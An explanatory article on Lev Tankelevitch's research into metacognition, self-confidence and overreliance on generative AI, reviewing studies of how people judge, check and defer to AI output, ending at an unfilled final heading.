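# Lev Tankelevitch on overreliance and preserving human judgment with AI

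## Who Lev Tankelevitch is and what he argues

Lev Tankelevitch is a behavioural scientist at Microsoft Research Cambridge, in the United Kingdom. He studies how people think while they work with generative AI systems such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, which produce text, code or images from a written prompt. He and his co-authors argue that these systems demand a lot of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. In their view, people who misjudge their own ability to evaluate AI output are liable to rely on it too much or too little.

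According to his staff biography, Tankelevitch did a PhD at Oxford on how attention interacts with reinforcement learning (learning from reward), using behavioural experiments, brain imaging and modelling. He then designed and analysed trials at the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public policy. One trial tested invitation messages for COVID-19 vaccination on about 2.3 million people. At Microsoft, he is part of the team behind *Tools for Thought*, a Microsoft Research project that began in June 2024 to explore how to protect and augment human thought in knowledge work.

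### Metacognition and the four abilities

The psychologist John Flavell popularised the idea of metacognition in the late 1970s, in work on how children become aware of their own thinking. Nelson and Narens later distinguished two levels of thinking. A person perceives, remembers, classifies and decides at the object level, and monitors and controls that work at the meta level. For example, readers are monitoring when they realise halfway down a page that they have taken none of it in, and exercising control when they go back to the top.

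Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues (2024) applied this psychology to generative AI in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, which won a Best Paper award at CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction. Tankelevitch is the first of the paper's seven authors and shares equal credit with Viktor Kewenig of University College London. The team reviewed research on metacognition and early user studies of chatbots and of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, without running an experiment of their own. They were looking for a common explanation of why people found the tools hard to use.

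Their explanation rests on four abilities, two of which, self-awareness and well-adjusted confidence, belong to monitoring. Self-awareness here mainly means being clear about one's own goals in a task. Well-adjusted confidence means estimating one's own ability accurately, and it has two components. Calibration is how closely a person's average confidence matches their average accuracy, and resolution is how well their confidence separates correct judgments from incorrect ones. A proofreader who feels 80 per cent sure about every sentence, and is right about 80 per cent of them, has perfect calibration but no resolution, because they are just as confident about the sentences they get wrong as the ones they get right.

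The remaining two abilities are forms of control. Task decomposition means breaking a task into concrete steps, and the authors concede that much of this is ordinary object-level thinking. Metacognitive flexibility means recognising that an approach has stopped working and switching to another.

Tankelevitch and colleagues also distinguish metacognitive demand from cognitive load, the total mental effort a task takes. Typing out a long prompt takes effort but little metacognition, whereas working out what to ask for is metacognitive. A tool can therefore save its user a great deal of effort on a task without reducing its metacognitive demand.

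### An email, written with AI

The paper and Tankelevitch's talks both use an email as their running example. Someone writing by hand to a senior colleague adopts the right tone without putting that intention into words. To get the same email from an AI system, the writer has to say that the recipient is senior and what tone suits them, and often has to split the job into instructions, such as combining notes, condensing them to two paragraphs, and adjusting the tone. Writing the prompt therefore requires self-awareness and task decomposition. The user studies suggest that people find this hard. When Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues asked non-experts to improve a chatbot by prompting, the participants struggled even to get started. Dang and colleagues found that writers had a much easier time when the system worked from their text than when they had to stop thinking about their argument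 and compose instructions.

The writer then needs well-adjusted confidence in their own ability to judge the output. In a Microsoft Research Forum talk on 5 March 2024, Tankelevitch (2024) called this stage "pretty straightforward" for an email and turned to a harder case, code in a programming language the user barely knows. Yet the paper uses an AI-written email to illustrate a difficulty at this same stage, the lack of an obvious objective measure of quality. Both points hold, because a writer can usually tell whether a draft sounds right but rarely receives a score to check that impression against. The writer therefore has little chance to learn how good their judgment is.

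If the draft disappoints, the writer has to work out what went wrong before revising the prompt. The prompt may have been vague, the settings may have been wrong, the system may be poor at this kind of task, or the result may be due to chance, since the same prompt can produce different text each time. Identifying the cause takes well-adjusted confidence in one's own prompting, and acting on it takes metacognitive flexibility. Some of Zamfirescu-Pereira's participants kept avoiding effective prompts even after the interviewer had shown them that the prompts worked. Tankelevitch and colleagues interpret this as partly a failure of metacognition, though they acknowledge that the system gave people almost no feedback on whether a prompt was any good.

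All of this depends on whether the writer decides to use AI for the email at all, a decision the paper calls an automation strategy. The writer has to know how the tool affects their work and how well they would do with and without it. They also need the flexibility to change habits that take more time than they save. Some experienced programmers do this. One switched off Copilot's automatic suggestions and used the tool only for repetitive code or out of curiosity. In a survey of programmers that the paper cites, 26 per cent gave distraction as a very important reason for avoiding such tools, and 38 per cent gave the time spent debugging or modifying generated code.

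Tankelevitch and his co-authors compare a person using AI to a manager who delegates to a team. A manager has to decide what to delegate, set goals, divide them into tasks that others can understand, assess the results and adjust the plan. The March 2024 essay that accompanied the talk extends the comparison. Someone who gets a bad output is like a manager who cannot tell whether the instructions were unclear or the team is underperforming, and someone using a fast, wordy system is like a manager whose team produces a lot of work but is only partly trustworthy.

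The comparison to managing people conveys the burden well, but it may be a poor guide to practice. AI systems make subtle errors that a human colleague would not, so a manager who relies on experience with people may check the wrong things. Zamfirescu-Pereira's participants had a similar problem. They carried over expectations from human conversation and preferred socially appropriate prompts to effective ones.

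### Overreliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance

Research on trust in automation provides terms for what happens when these judgments go wrong. In a 2004 review of that research, John Lee and Katrina See distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. People who trust a machine beyond its capabilities tend to rely on it where it fails, while those who trust it too little may leave a capable machine unused. Lee and See urged designers to aim for trust that matches a machine's capabilities rather than for more trust.

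Overreliance on AI means accepting output that is wrong or unsuitable, as when someone sends a customer an AI-drafted email with the wrong delivery date. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that would have helped, as when someone distrusts an accurate AI summary of a long email thread and spends an hour rereading the thread. Appropriate reliance means using output when it is good and setting it aside when it is not. For example, someone might keep the AI's minutes of a meeting but strike out an action point that nobody agreed to.

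Max Schemmer and colleagues turned the last idea into a measurement in 2023. A person first answers a question alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. Two fractions follow:

- Relative AI reliance: among the cases where the person started out wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: among the cases where the person started out right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held to their own answer.

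Someone whose reliance is perfectly appropriate scores 1 on both measures. Someone who accepts all advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who ignores all advice gets the reverse. How often a person follows the AI is therefore a poor measure of whether their reliance is appropriate. A person who follows it nine times in ten may be relying on it appropriately, if the AI is right those nine times and the person rejects its one wrong answer.

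This measure needs a correct answer and an initial human answer. In the email example, there is no correct answer, and the writer usually hasn't drafted anything before seeing the AI's version. Whether they rely on the AI appropriately therefore depends almost entirely on their own sense of whether they can judge the text, which is the subject of Tankelevitch's argument.

### The diagnosis and the remedy

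Tankelevitch argues that people's reliance on generative AI depends heavily on their self-confidence, meaning their estimate of their own ability to do a task or judge an AI's output, and that this estimate is often inaccurate. Self-confidence is different from confidence in the AI, which is a person's estimate of how good the system is. Tankelevitch and his colleagues expect the two to interact but concentrate on self-confidence because only it is a judgment about one's own mind. They suspect that several features of generative AI, such as how quickly and easily it produces long texts, make self-confidence harder to adjust.

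In 2024 this was a hypothesis with indirect support. The authors drew on experiments with older AI systems, which classify or recommend, and noted that nobody had yet measured and manipulated users' self-confidence with generative AI. On *Abstracts*, in a Microsoft Research Podcast episode dated 29 February 2024, Tankelevitch announced a study to begin filling that gap. He was designing it with Clara Colombatto, a researcher at the University of Waterloo and University College London, to see how people's confidence in themselves, and in planning together with an AI, affects how much they rely on its output.

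The remedy is to build tools that support thinking. The 2024 paper proposes two ways to do this: helping people plan, reflect and evaluate themselves as they work, and lowering the metacognitive demand through better explanations and customisation. These can conflict, since the first requires the user to think more and the second removes some of the thinking.

The weight Tankelevitch gives the two steps varies across his public statements. In the early ones he talks mainly about usability. He told the Microsoft Research Podcast that people struggle to write prompts, to know whether an output is right and to fit AI into their work. Above all, he wanted listeners to remember that AI's real potential lies in helping people "clarify their intentions and goals" and act on them. He linked this to the early computing pioneers' vision of tools for thought, and credited the idea of AI as a coach to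 Jake Hofman, David Rothschild and Dan Goldstein, of Microsoft Research in New York. These early statements hardly mention overreliance, although the March 2024 essay says cautiously that an appropriate level of confidence matters because it "may influence the extent of over- or under-reliance on this technology".

By February 2025, Tankelevitch was speaking more firmly. Berger (2025), in the Fortune article *AI might already be warping our brains*, reported on a survey of 319 knowledge workers and quoted an email in which he said that "AI works best as a thought partner, complementing the work people do." He added that AI which challenges people "drives better decisions and stronger outcomes". This goes well beyond the 2024 paper, which proposed such tools but didn't test them, and he works for a company that sells AI assistants. He was more careful about the survey itself, saying it suggests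 that people may review outputs less critically when they see a task as low-stakes.

The direction of cause and effect also differs between statements. In the 2024 paper, self-confidence influences reliance. In the summary of that paper on Microsoft Research's Tools for Thought page, written in the team's collective voice, novices often over-rely on AI and misaligned confidence is a result. Both could be true, but testing them requires different experiments, and correcting people's confidence would reduce overreliance much less if only the second were true.

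For the same reason, it matters which statements are Tankelevitch's alone and which he shares with collaborators. He speaks for himself in the talk, the podcast answers, the Fortune statement and his social media posts. He is the essay's only named author, but he writes "we" throughout and credits six collaborators at the end. He is first author of the 2024 paper and of *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a synthesis of a workshop held at CHI that year. Hao-Ping Lee led the survey of 319 workers, on which Tankelevitch is third of seven authors.

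The team's best-known slogan comes from Tankelevitch's colleague Advait Sarkar, who asked an audience in Vienna in September 2025 whether they would prefer "a tool that thinks for you, or a tool that makes you think". On Bluesky that November, Tankelevitch (2025) praised Sarkar's "powerful case" for AI that augments people's thinking and described the vision behind it as the team's.

### From confidence to goals

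In 2026 Tankelevitch's emphasis moved towards the start of the task, when people set goals. In *Goals as First-Class Abstractions in Human-AI Collaboration*, a CHI workshop paper, Tankelevitch and Rintel (2026) observe that as AI takes over more of the production in knowledge work, people are left with planning, orchestration and evaluation. All of these depend on goals, which people tend to leave unstated or confuse with outputs. Tankelevitch and Rintel reviewed commercial tools and found that these help people track goals, but not articulate them, align them with other people's or use them in context. They want software to store goals explicitly and use those goals to direct the work of both people and AI agents.

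The abstract of the 2026 paper doesn't mention confidence. But the change is smaller than it looks, because awareness of one's own goals was already the first of the four abilities and the main message of the podcast. The kind of AI being discussed has changed. Someone who hands a long task to an agent sees fewer intermediate drafts to react to, and has more reason to decide beforehand what a good result would be.

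A stated goal also gives people something to judge against later. The Tools for Thought team has some evidence of this from meetings, where Tankelevitch and Rintel test their ideas. Fifteen professionals tried two prototypes that kept a meeting's goals in view, and said that clarifying the goals first helped them tell when the discussion had gone off track. They found the prototype that interrupted them effective but socially disruptive. These findings are self-reported by a small group, and the summary includes no measure of whether the meetings reached better decisions.

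Tankelevitch has meanwhile continued to work on the broader programme. He is fourth of sixteen authors on Zhang, von Felten and colleagues' (2026) proposal for a second CHI workshop, with a subtitle about moving "from vision to implementation". The workshop's organisers asked participants to specify which outcomes a tool for thought should help people achieve, and how to augment their cognition without eroding it.

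## How misjudged confidence affects reliance on AI

Tankelevitch's argument depends on how well people know when to trust their own judgment. Psychologists can put numbers on both parts of well-adjusted confidence. They ask people how sure they are of each of a series of judgments, then compare the answers with the results. In their simplest forms, the two measures are:

- Calibration: mean confidence minus mean accuracy. Zero is perfect, a positive number means overconfidence and a negative number means underconfidence.
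- Resolution: mean confidence when right minus mean confidence when wrong. A higher number is better.

Suppose Ana and Ben each review ten AI answers and approve them all. Seven of the answers are sound, so both reviewers are right 70 per cent of the time. Ana is 70 per cent sure of every answer, while Ben is 90 per cent sure of each sound answer and 50 per cent sure of each faulty one.

| | Ana | Ben |
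|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Mean accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Calibration | 0 | +0.08 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.40 |

Ana is better calibrated but doesn't know which answers to recheck. Ben is slightly overconfident, but he doubts exactly the three faulty answers. He looks even worse on expected calibration error, a finer measure that Cau and Spano (2025) use in *Beyond Awareness*. It averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, which gives 0 for Ana and 0.22 for Ben. Good calibration alone therefore doesn't prevent overreliance, and good resolution prevents it only if Ben acts on his doubts.

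### How AI output can mislead people about their own judgment

Tankelevitch and colleagues describe several ways generative AI could distort people's confidence in their evaluation of its output. One is processing fluency, how easy information feels to take in, which people often mistake for a sign that it is correct. In experiments the paper cites, people judged answers as more correct when they appeared sooner after the question. People whose online searches returned results faster were more confident that they would remember the information, although the speed did not appear to affect their memory. AI that writes a polished page in seconds gives readers similar cues. These may raise readers' confidence in the text and in their own ability to judge it, and confident people tend to think for less time and change their minds less often.

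People may apply a lower standard when AI output is long. The psychologist Rakefet Ackerman found that the longer people spent on a reasoning problem, the less sure they needed to be before giving an answer, even when they were free to say "I don't know". Someone checking a twenty-page AI-written report may likewise accept it with less confidence than they would require for a short email. This can happen even when people judge their confidence accurately. A reader may know that they are only 60 per cent sure of the report and still approve it because checking the rest would take all afternoon.

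People also get little feedback on their judgment. In the email example, the draft comes without a score, and a bad result can have several causes. In a study by Gmeiner and colleagues, manufacturing designers could not tell whether features of an AI-generated design were intentional or glitches. Some people who wrote with a language model found its suggestions helpful even when they didn't use them, which makes it hard to tell whether the model helped them or they only felt that it did.

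There is some evidence that feedback matters. In the experiment behind *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in their own decisions moved closer to the confidence that an AI system displayed, but it moved less when they learned straight away whether each decision was correct. The evidence that fluency and length matter is less direct, because it comes from studies of problem-solving, memory and web search. Tankelevitch and his co-authors call for experiments that vary the speed, wording and length of AI output and measure how carefully people check it.

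### Why overconfidence can also lead to under-reliance

The 2024 paper cites research showing that people who misjudge their own ability can rely on AI too much or too little.

Overconfidence can make people ignore good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) found that people who did badly on a logical reasoning task tended to overestimate their own ability, and relied too little on AI as a result. Their overestimation is an instance of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) suggests that people who also underestimate the AI may rely on it even less.

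Low self-confidence tends to have the opposite effect. It makes people more likely to use outside tools to reduce the mental work a task requires, which is called cognitive offloading. People who doubt their memory or knowledge tend to set more reminders and search for more information than more confident people who perform equally well. Tankelevitch and colleagues see a similar pattern in programming, where some less experienced users turned to Copilot before attempting any of the work themselves. But they also cite a study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues that found no evidence of overreliance among novices learning to program with generative AI.

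Separating self-confidence in doing a task from self-confidence in judging an AI's output makes these findings easier to reconcile. A programmer who overrates their own coding may reject good AI-generated code, which is under-reliance. If they also overrate their ability to spot bugs, they may accept bad code after a quick look, which is overreliance.

The most direct evidence available in 2024 came from studies of AI systems that recommend rather than generate. In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied people solving chess puzzles with AI help. The published data cover 100 participants and 30 puzzles, and participants first chose their own move for each puzzle. Their self-confidence predicted whether they relied on the AI, while their confidence in the AI did not. Lu and Yin found that when people had no information about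 an AI system's accuracy, they judged it by how often it agreed with them, but only if they were confident in their own answers. Confident people could therefore come to trust a system that makes the same mistakes they do.

### Who asks for advice, and what they miss

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied these questions with generative AI in two preregistered experiments, recording their main hypotheses and analyses in advance. In the first, 200 people in the United States planned four events: a staff retreat, a recruitment day, a camping trip and a dinner party. For each event, they could ask for advice that GPT-4 had written beforehand. The researchers had deleted one key step from each piece of advice, such as catering for the retreat or transport for the camping trip. They warned participants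 that AI can make mistakes and offered $10 for the most complete plan for each event.

Participants asked for advice on 81 per cent of the events. Unlike in the chess study, both kinds of confidence predicted whether they asked. The odds of asking were about five times higher for people whose confidence in the AI was one standard deviation above average, and about five times lower for people whose self-confidence was that far above average. Colombatto and her co-authors suggest that the chess players had little basis for judging their AI because it gave moves without reasons.

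Many participants then copied the advice. Just over half of the plans written with advice were more than 80 per cent similar to the AI's text. Only 15 per cent of these plans included the deleted step, compared with 30 per cent of the plans written without advice. But participants chose whether to ask for advice, so the difference might reflect the kind of person who asks.

The second experiment removed that problem by randomly assigning 300 people to see advice or not on two of the four events, this time with three steps deleted from each piece of advice. People who saw advice included 18 per cent of the deleted steps, compared with 25 per cent for people who didn't. Advice therefore caused people to leave out more of these steps, but the gap of seven percentage points was about half as large as in the first experiment. Most people missed most of the deleted steps either way. People who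 saw advice still wrote fuller plans overall, covering 56 per cent of the steps in a model plan, compared with 44 per cent for those who didn't.

Colombatto and colleagues conclude that people did not check the output thoroughly. That is plausible, but a missing step is harder to notice than a false statement, and a ready-made list may have stopped people from thinking further.

Misjudged confidence does little to explain the omissions. In the first experiment, neither self-confidence nor confidence in the AI predicted whether a plan included the deleted step. In the second, people with more self-confidence included more of the deleted steps, and this relationship was about the same with and without advice. The most likely reason is that some of them were better at planning events.

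### How advice changes confidence

In the second experiment, which assigned advice at random, seeing advice also increased people's confidence in the AI. After planning an event, people who had seen advice were about a quarter of a standard deviation more confident in the AI than those who had not.

The paper also says that advice boosts people's confidence in themselves, but the evidence for this is weak. Average self-confidence after the task was the same whether or not people saw advice. The claim depends on a barely statistically significant result, that self-confidence before and after the task was less strongly related among people who saw advice. Because the averages were the same, this pattern suggests that advice raised the self-confidence of people who began unsure and slightly lowered that of people who began sure. The first experiment suggests the opposite of the paper's claim,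 since self-confidence grew more among people who declined advice.

The changes did not last either. When everyone planned a final event without help, those who had seen advice earlier were no more confident in themselves or in the AI than the rest. By contrast, Cau and Spano report that the drift in *As Confidence Aligns* persisted after the AI's help ended. The tasks may explain the difference, because people learn little from planning a camping trip about how well they would plan a dinner party.

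The effects are much larger when the AI is nearly always wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let everyone decline to answer. Some participants could also get answers from an AI model that almost always got these questions wrong.

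In one of the experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the time, and people with access to it only 3 per cent. Across the three experiments that scored correctness, people who had no money at stake answered 27.5 per cent of questions correctly without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. The AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers that people would otherwise have given, which is a clear case of overreliance.

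One experiment also asked participants how confident they were in each answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Mean confidence was 30 without AI and 76 with it. If these ratings are read as percentages, people without AI were almost perfectly calibrated, since they got 28 per cent of the questions right. People with AI got 10 per cent right, so they were overconfident by about 66 points. Because participants rated their confidence in the answers, we can't tell from the ratings whether they thought more highly of their own judgment or simply believed the AI.

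Disagreement with an AI can lower people's confidence rather than raise it. In the experiment behind *To Err Is AI!*, participants' confidence clearly fell when the AI contradicted a decision they had already made. Marcoccia's participants could look at the AI's answer before committing to their own, so many of them may never have noticed a conflict.

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) tested people using an AI that was right about two-thirds of the time. In their first experiment, 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. Their mean confidence was 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong, a resolution of about 0.05, compared with Ben's 0.40. With so small a difference,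 their doubts would have helped them very little in deciding which answers to recheck.

The second experiment suggests that AI did not cause this overconfidence. Fernandes and colleagues offered 452 people a bonus for estimating their own scores accurately, and had some of them work without AI. People with AI overestimated their scores by 3.8 points (17.1 against 13.3), and people without it by 3.9 (13.6 against 9.7). AI raised scores and estimates by about the same amount. Resolution was similarly poor in both groups. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

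Confidence rose in both sets of experiments, but accuracy rose only when the advice was mostly right and fell when it was nearly always wrong. Although the tasks differed, people seem to gain confidence from having an answer in front of them, largely regardless of whether it is good. Marcoccia and her co-authors acknowledge that they did not test an AI that is usually correct. With such a system, saying "I don't know" less often would frequently be sensible.

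### What paying for accuracy changed

Marcoccia and colleagues also tested whether people would be more careful when money was at stake. In three of the experiments, they paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer cost nothing.

| People with AI advice | Correct, no payment | Correct, with payment | Declined, no payment | Declined, with payment |
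|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment explained once | 10% | 17% | 1% | 2% |
| Reminder at every question | 11% | 16% | 2% | 8% |
| Reminder, advice shown automatically | 7% | 14% | 1% | 7% |

Payment made people rely on the AI less. In the two experiments where people could choose whether to ask for advice, those who were paid asked on fewer of the six questions, 4.9 instead of 5.4 in the first and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the second. They still declined to answer far less often than people without AI, who declined about 40 per cent of the time when the researchers paid them and reminded them of the stakes. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but the data did not support this.

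Payment, however, hardly changed people's confidence. In the experiment that measured it, people with AI rated their confidence at 76 without payment and 73.5 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Their reliance on bad advice still fell, so incentives can evidently reduce overreliance without first correcting people's confidence.

### Which way the cause runs

Colombatto, Marcoccia and their colleagues randomly assigned access to advice, so their results support a causal claim that advice raises people's confidence, both in the AI and in their own answers. The results don't establish that poor calibration causes overreliance. To show that, researchers would have to randomly vary people's confidence and measure how much faulty output they accept, which none of these experiments with generative AI did. The strong link between low self-confidence and asking for advice is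 only a correlation, and people who are bad at planning events have good reason to ask for help.

The closest evidence comes from simpler decisions. Colombatto and her co-authors cite Ma and colleagues, who found that exercises to correct people's self-confidence could improve their reliance on AI but were not enough on their own. Cau and Spano found that telling people how well calibrated they were did not by itself improve their later decisions.

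In the experiments with generative AI, Colombatto and her co-authors asked people how confident they were in planning an event, while Fernandes, Marcoccia and their colleagues asked how confident people were in their answers. None of them asked people how well they could judge the AI's output, which is the kind of self-confidence central to the 2024 account of evaluation. A direct test would change how good people think they are at finding errors in AI output, without changing their actual ability, and count the errors they miss.

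## What happens to judgment when people check AI output instead of producing it

A lawyer who spends all day approving AI-written contracts no longer practices drafting, which is how lawyers learn to recognize a bad clause. The lawyer may also know less about each contract because they made none of the choices in it. Over months, this loss of practice and context could weaken the lawyer's ability to judge contracts. This problem would develop more slowly than misplaced confidence in a single answer.

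### From control rooms to Copilot

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation affected the people supervising it in factories and aircraft. Designers automated what they could and left the operators everything else, including taking over when the automation failed. But skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched a process for months may handle it like a beginner. Failures also tend to require more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on skills their supervisors had learned as manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

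Operators need time to build up context. Manual operators sometimes came in a quarter or half an hour before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly can't do this. Even highly motivated people who are already watching the plant can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator can't check each decision, only whether the results look acceptable.

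Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, applied this research to AI assistants. Auste Simkute, of the University of Edinburgh, and Tankelevitch share equal credit for the paper, which reviews earlier studies, mostly of programmers. It gives four reasons why people lose productivity with generative AI:

- **Production-to-evaluation shift:** people spend their time reviewing work they did not produce and understand less well.
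- **Unhelpful workflow restructuring:** prompting and adapting output become new tasks, while the familiar order of steps and useful feedback disappear.
- **Task interruptions:** suggestions arrive while people are thinking, and people feel they have to read them.
- **Task-complexity polarisation:** easy tasks get easier and hard tasks get harder.

In one study they cite, Vaithilingam and colleagues compared Copilot with ordinary autocomplete. Programmers using Copilot more often failed to finish their tasks, and were no faster when they did finish. Some said they had no intuition about where a bug might be in code they hadn't written. In another study, both expert and novice copywriters did worse work when AI wrote most of the text than when it only gave feedback on what they wrote.

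These studies are good evidence for the loss of context but not for a loss of skill, which is not among the four reasons and which a short user study could hardly detect. They also tested early tools. Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* describes a later randomised trial by the nonprofit Model Evaluation & Threat Research, in which software developers expected AI to speed up their work by 24 per cent but took 19 per cent longer with it. The tools in that trial date from 2025 and are also now well behind the best available.

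### The survey of 319 knowledge workers

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people about checking AI output in their own jobs. All of them used generative AI at work at least once a week, and nearly all used ChatGPT. Each described three recent uses, which gave 936 usable examples.

For each example, participants said whether they had done any critical thinking, yes or no, and explained their answer. They also rated whether AI had changed the effort needed for six mental activities: recalling information, understanding it, applying it, analysing it, combining ideas and evaluating the result. These six come from a taxonomy of learning goals that the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his colleagues published in 1956. Participants used scales from 1 to 5 to rate their confidence in the AI, in their own ability to do the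 task without it, and in their ability to evaluate its output.

Participants reported critical thinking in 59 per cent of the examples. Lee and his co-authors' statistical model estimates how the odds of a "yes" differed with each factor when the others stayed the same:

| Factor | Coefficient (log odds) | Odds of reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI, per point | −0.69 | 50% lower |
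| Self-confidence in doing the task, per point | +0.26 | 30% higher |
| Self-confidence in evaluating the output, per point | +0.31 | 36% higher |
| Tendency to reflect on one's work, per standard deviation | +0.52 | 68% higher |

All four results are statistically significant, but the two for self-confidence are much weaker than the other two. The type of task made no detectable difference.

In the survey, people who were more confident in their ability to evaluate AI output reported more critical thinking. The experiments on AI advice didn't measure this kind of confidence. The survey result doesn't fit a simple picture of overconfident reviewers approving whatever they see. But the survey didn't test how well people could evaluate output, so some of their confidence may have been misplaced.

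Most participants said AI made thinking easier. The share of examples in which participants reported less effort ranged from 79 per cent for understanding information to 55 per cent for evaluation. Evaluation also became harder most often, in 16 per cent of examples, compared with 4 or 5 per cent for each of the other activities.

The written answers suggest that people's effort shifted as well as shrank. Lee and colleagues describe three shifts. People spent less time gathering information and more verifying it, like the lawyer who found that ChatGPT made up material to support whatever point he was making. They spent less time solving problems and more fitting the AI's answers into their work. One programmer said making generated code match his own took more effort than writing it himself. They also moved from carrying out tasks to "stewardship", which means guiding the AI and judging its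 work while remaining accountable for the result.

Participants also described what kept them from thinking critically about the output or acting on their doubts:

| Obstacle | Participants who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| They trusted or relied on the AI | 83 |
| They didn't know how to improve its response | 72 |
| They couldn't readily inspect the response, for example because they lacked the knowledge | 58 |
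| The task seemed trivial | 55 |
| They lacked time | 44 |
| The output was secondary to their goal | 14 |
| Checking was not part of their job | 11 |

A sales representative said he had little time to ponder the results because he risked losing his job if he missed his daily quota. A marketing writer left verification to another part of her team. By contrast, 116 people said they thought critically to avoid bad outcomes. One was a pharmacist who might have been suspended over an error in her professional development records. Only 13 people thought critically to improve their own skills, so few seem to treat checking as practice.

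### What the survey can and cannot show

Some press accounts misdescribed the survey. The Star's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to critical thinking?*, an agency story, described it as an experiment by a team "led by Lev Tankelevitch". It was a self-report survey, and its first author is Hao-Ping Lee of Carnegie Mellon University. 404 Media's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Makes Human Cognition "Atrophied and Unprepared"* took its headline from a passage in the paper's introduction that paraphrases Bainbridge. The survey did not test whether anyone's abilities had declined.

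The philosophers Brown and Ellerton (2025), in *Is AI making us stupider?*, object that the survey relied too heavily on self-report and on a taxonomy that has fallen out of favour. They also question whether it measured critical thinking, since many participants counted checking that the output did what they had asked as critical thinking. Lee and his co-authors concede that some participants confused using less effort overall with using less effort to think critically, especially when they liked the output.

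The authors also say that their analysis does not establish causation. Confidence in the AI may make people check less, but people who check often may also find more errors and lose confidence. The task may also explain both the confidence and the lack of checking. Someone fixing the grammar of a short note, for example, has good reason to trust the AI and little reason to think hard about the result. The survey did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show how often skipping the check led to overreliance.

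Evidence of lasting skill loss is thin elsewhere too. In *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) found 584 empirical papers, only 21 of them on modern AI tools. Those 21 relied overwhelmingly on self-report, and the reviewers describe the erosion of higher-level thinking as a hypothesis. In *Over reliance on chatbots can diminish critical thinking skills*, Mansoor reports on a four-week study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that did measure accuracy. In it, 67 people judged whether news headlines and images were real, and those who relied too much on AI got worse at spotting misinformation. This is closer to evidence of lasting skill loss, but four weeks is short, and people who were already struggling may have relied on the AI more.

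Another objection is about who paid for the research. Six of the survey's seven authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI assistants. When Undark asked for interviews in 2025, Microsoft declined through its public relations firm, and Tankelevitch sent a written statement instead. He wrote that people who see a task as low-stakes "may not review AI outputs as critically", much as he had told Berger that February. He also wrote that research on AI and cognition is "essential to helping us design tools that promote critical thinking". In the published parts of the statement, he does not address the conflict of interest.

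Undark accuses the survey paper of "a particular spin" for suggesting that AI helpfully reduces workers' mental load. This is a weak example, because the paper makes that remark while explaining why confident workers report more effort. The survey's main result is also awkward for a company selling AI. Commercial interest is more likely to have shaped the recommendations, since the authors propose redesigned AI tools and training and do not discuss using AI less.

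### Skipping the check to save effort

Tankelevitch's statement to Undark also fits a rival explanation, in which people skip checks because checking isn't worth the trouble. A check pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that the person would catch the error, L the loss if they don't, and c the cost of checking. Suppose a meeting summary has a 5 per cent chance of containing an error that would cost £20, and the reader would catch half of such errors. A check is then worth 50p on average, but five minutes of the time of someone paid £30 an hour costs £2.50. If the document is a contract and the error would cost £20,000, the same check is worth £500.

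Many of the survey answers fit this account. People said they skipped checks on trivial tasks, under time pressure or when a colleague would check later, and took more care when mistakes could hurt them. Tankelevitch made the same point, saying that "when the stakes are higher, people naturally engage in more critical evaluation" (New Scientist, quoted in The Star). In Marcoccia's experiments, paying people for accuracy also made them rely less on bad advice, though they still accepted a great deal of it.

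But people may get the estimates in this calculation wrong. Their estimate of p depends on their confidence in the AI, and their estimate of d on their confidence in their own ability to evaluate its output. Some participants believed the AI's information was always true, so they put p at zero. Others knew they couldn't recognise an error in an unfamiliar subject. For them d is close to zero, so checking alone achieves little even when the stakes are high, and they would do better to ask an expert. Saving effort is therefore sensible only when people judge the AI and themselves reasonably well. The two explanations overlap, and the survey can't separate them because Lee and his co-authors measured neither the stakes nor the errors.

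The formula also treats every task as independent. Lee and colleagues argue that people who think critically only when the stakes are high will be out of practice when they need to. Skipping any one check could then be reasonable even though the habit is harmful. They cite Bainbridge and a 1998 review of how skills decay for the claim about lost practice, since their own survey did not follow anyone over time.

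### What this means for human oversight

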